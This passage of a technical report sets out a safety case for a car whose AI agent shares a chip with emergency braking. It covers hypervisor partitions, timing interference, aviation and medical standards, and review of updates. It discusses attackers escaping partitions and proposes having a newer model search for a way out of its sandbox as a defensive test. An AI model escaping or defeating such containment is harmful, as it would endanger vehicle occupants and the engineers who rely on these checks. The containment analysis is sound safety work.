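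The flaw had existed for sixteen years in code that computers rarely use. According to automotivecloudwatch, patching it therefore doesn't repair the safety case. The assessor still faces tens of millions of lines of Linux code, which nobody on the car's development team can review in full. The newsletter recommends a smaller certified hypervisor, a separation kernel or a safety island for the ASIL D boundary, with Linux running everything else.

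Januscape is weaker evidence against Red Hat's design than it first appears, because it affects KVM on Intel and AMD processors, while many car chips are Arm-based and Red Hat separates its software with containers. BlackBerry's four disclosures in 2026 showed that small certified kernels also have flaws. If any serious flaw were enough to show that a boundary is inadequate, the boundary in BlackBerry's QNX would be inadequate too.

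The argument about size is stronger, and it applies to both containers and KVM because both depend on the Linux kernel. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Red Hat claims ASIL B for its Linux and its critic objects to ASIL D. The critic is right about the braking function in the illustrative car, and Red Hat's certificate would not support a different conclusion. For an ASIL B function, an assessor could reasonably accept Red Hat's approach if the accelerator driver also met the conditions of that approach.

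### How aviation and medicine handle the problem

Aviation authorities have the most detailed guidance on interference between processor cores. An international group of them published a position paper, CAST-32, in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016. Europe replaced it with official guidance, AMC 20-193, in January 2022, and the United States followed with the almost identical AC 20-193 in January 2024.

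CAST-32A has ten objectives for the two most critical levels of aircraft software and six for the third. For the top two levels, the applicant must identify every interference channel and verify that its countermeasure works. The applicant must also show that the programs together never need more of a shared resource than the hardware can provide. Engineers test this with interference generators, which work like the memory test programs described earlier.

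Under the guidance, an applicant that can show robust partitioning, meaning that the computer strictly separates both resources and time, may check each program's worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, the applicant must test all the programs together in their final configuration. By that standard, a carmaker without robust partitioning would have to repeat the braking function's timing tests whenever it changed the agent. ISO 26262 also requires protection against timing interference, but it has no equally detailed set of objectives for multicore chips.

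Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, which divides software into classes A, B and C by the harm it could cause. Class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Each part of a program inherits the class of the whole unless the maker can justify a lower one, usually by segregating that part from the rest.

An infusion pump with a voice assistant would be a medical version of the illustrative car. The software that controls the flow of a drug is class C, and so is the assistant if the two can affect each other. The maker could run the flow control on a separate processor that also enforces the maximum dose. It would then have to explain how the segregation stays effective, for instance because the processors share no memory. QNX has also certified its safety hypervisor for class C, so the maker could instead separate the two on one chip, but it would have more interference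 channels to examine.

### What the AI and cybersecurity rules add

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not the system's nominal performance. It therefore doesn't address dangerous decisions that an AI makes when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety risks from AI in vehicles, including errors that come from training data. In the illustrative car, this specification matters most for the neural network that recognizes obstacles.

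The specification is less helpful with a general-purpose agent. Feakins and colleagues point out that carmakers can't trace a general-purpose model's development from the data to the finished product, as they usually would. The specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves in line with human values and its intended purpose. Its suggestions include adversarial testing and written values, but telling a model how to behave is untested as a safeguard in a car.

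Feakins and colleagues also drafted a safety argument for a language model that helps to steer. They left parts of it incomplete because existing safeguards were inadequate. In their tests, most models were too slow to steer safely, and their commands contained repeated errors. It was also unclear how a safety monitor would work. The illustrative car avoids these problems because none of its braking requirements depends on the agent.

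ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. Engineers identify what an attacker might want to control, trace the possible routes to it and judge how feasible each is. They must also watch for new vulnerabilities after the car goes on sale. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks, including those from suppliers, before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

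A separate security argument is necessary because arguments about accidents often depend on probability. A random change to the obstacle list has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum, but an attacker who can write to the list can recalculate the checksum.

The assumption that barriers fail independently also doesn't hold against an attacker. If two barriers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing by accident during an hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But an attacker can break the first barrier, keep it open while working on the second, and then use the same method on every car of that model.

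The analysis in this case assumes that the agent will do anything its partition permits, which covers much of what an attacker could do from inside the partition. But the carmaker still has to test the partition against someone trying to break out of it.

### A safety case for the illustrative car

The main claim is that nothing the agent's virtual machine does, by accident or under an attacker's control, can make emergency braking violate its safety requirements. It applies to one chip, one version of the software and one configuration, up to a stated temperature.

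In this version, the braking function has its own core, and hardware limits the agent's memory traffic. The engineers have put the agent's programs and model in 8 gigabytes of memory. The vehicle's controls check the agent's requests.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: the agent and its accelerator jobs cannot change the braking program, its data or the obstacle list | Hypervisor certificate, configuration table from the finished car, list of every device with direct memory access, tests that attempt forbidden writes | The car meets the safety manual's conditions, the accelerator separates the agent's jobs from those of obstacle recognition, and the hypervisor has no exploitable flaw |
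| Time: braking finishes within 20 ms and always has a recent obstacle list | Calculation of the longest running time, stress tests, hot-chamber test | The chip has a maximum delay for each memory access, and the accelerator runs obstacle recognition on schedule |
| Commands: no request from the agent can disable, delay or trigger emergency braking | List of permitted calls, separate path to the brake ECU, tests with a program that sends every kind of request | No diagnostic command or software update provides another route |

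A fault in the power supply could defeat all three sub-claims at once, so the case also needs the dependent failure analysis for the safety island.

The command sub-claim is the strongest because the list of calls is short, an assessor can test every entry, and the braking partition accepts nothing from the messaging partition. The assessor should also check the diagnostic commands, because the Nissan Leaf's gateway let such commands through.

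The memory sub-claim depends on software that the carmaker did not write and usually can't inspect. The certificate is useful evidence, but it can't rule out an undiscovered flaw. If the carmaker used seL4, it could replace part of the certificate with a mathematical proof, although it would still have to justify the proof's assumptions about the accelerator.

The time sub-claim is the weakest. In the earlier calculation, the braking function needed 4 ms and waited for memory 20,000 times. It would therefore miss its 20 ms deadline only if other traffic added an average of more than:

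(20 ms − 4 ms) / 20,000 = 800 nanoseconds per wait

That is about five times the average extra wait that Zhang and Ma measured on the DGX Spark. If heat halved the core's speed, the calculation would take 8 ms and the limit would fall to 600 nanoseconds. Both limits are comfortably above the measured average, but the sub-claim needs a guaranteed maximum. Assumptions about memory delays can be very wrong, as the 346-fold slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3 shows.

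The case for obstacle recognition is even weaker because it shares both the accelerator and the memory with the agent, and no published measurement establishes an upper limit on how long an agent could delay it on an automotive chip. An assessor should therefore reject the time sub-claim until the chip company guarantees a maximum delay or the carmaker gives obstacle recognition its own accelerator and memory.

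### Testing the case against an update

Suppose the carmaker replaces the agent's 8-billion-parameter model with one that has 14 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters occupy 7 gigabytes, which leaves 1 of the virtual machine's 8 gigabytes for Linux and the conversation. The virtual machine might run out of memory and crash, but the hypervisor would not allocate more to it.

If the hardware limits the agent to 50 gigabytes a second, the new model produces about 7 tokens a second, down from 12.5, but the braking function's time limit doesn't change. The command tests also remain valid because they never involved the model.

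The case still holds after this update only if its evidence came from the partition's limits. A heat test run with the old model would no longer be enough, because the new model might keep the accelerator busier. The carmaker can avoid repeating the test for each model by testing with a program that draws as much power as the agent's partition can.

Other updates require more work.

| Change | What the carmaker has to review |
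|---|---|
| New model in the same partition | Whether the old tests already covered its maximum load |
| New tool for the agent | The command sub-claim |
| New accelerator driver inside the agent's virtual machine | Whether the IOMMU and traffic limits still apply to every job |
| New firmware or software in the accelerator service | The memory and time sub-claims |
| New hypervisor version | All three sub-claims |

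A more capable model may also find a hypervisor flaw that the old one missed, so the carmaker should first run the new model on a test computer and have it search for a way out of its partition. If it finds one, the memory sub-claim fails, even if the hypervisor is certified.

The carmaker wants to install a security patch quickly, but a certificate with the 2015 wording would not cover the patched version until that version appeared on the approved list. automotivecloudwatch notes that even a kernel patch can require an impact analysis, new tests and changes to the safety argument. The carmaker should agree in advance with its supplier and assessor on how quickly they can review an urgent patch.
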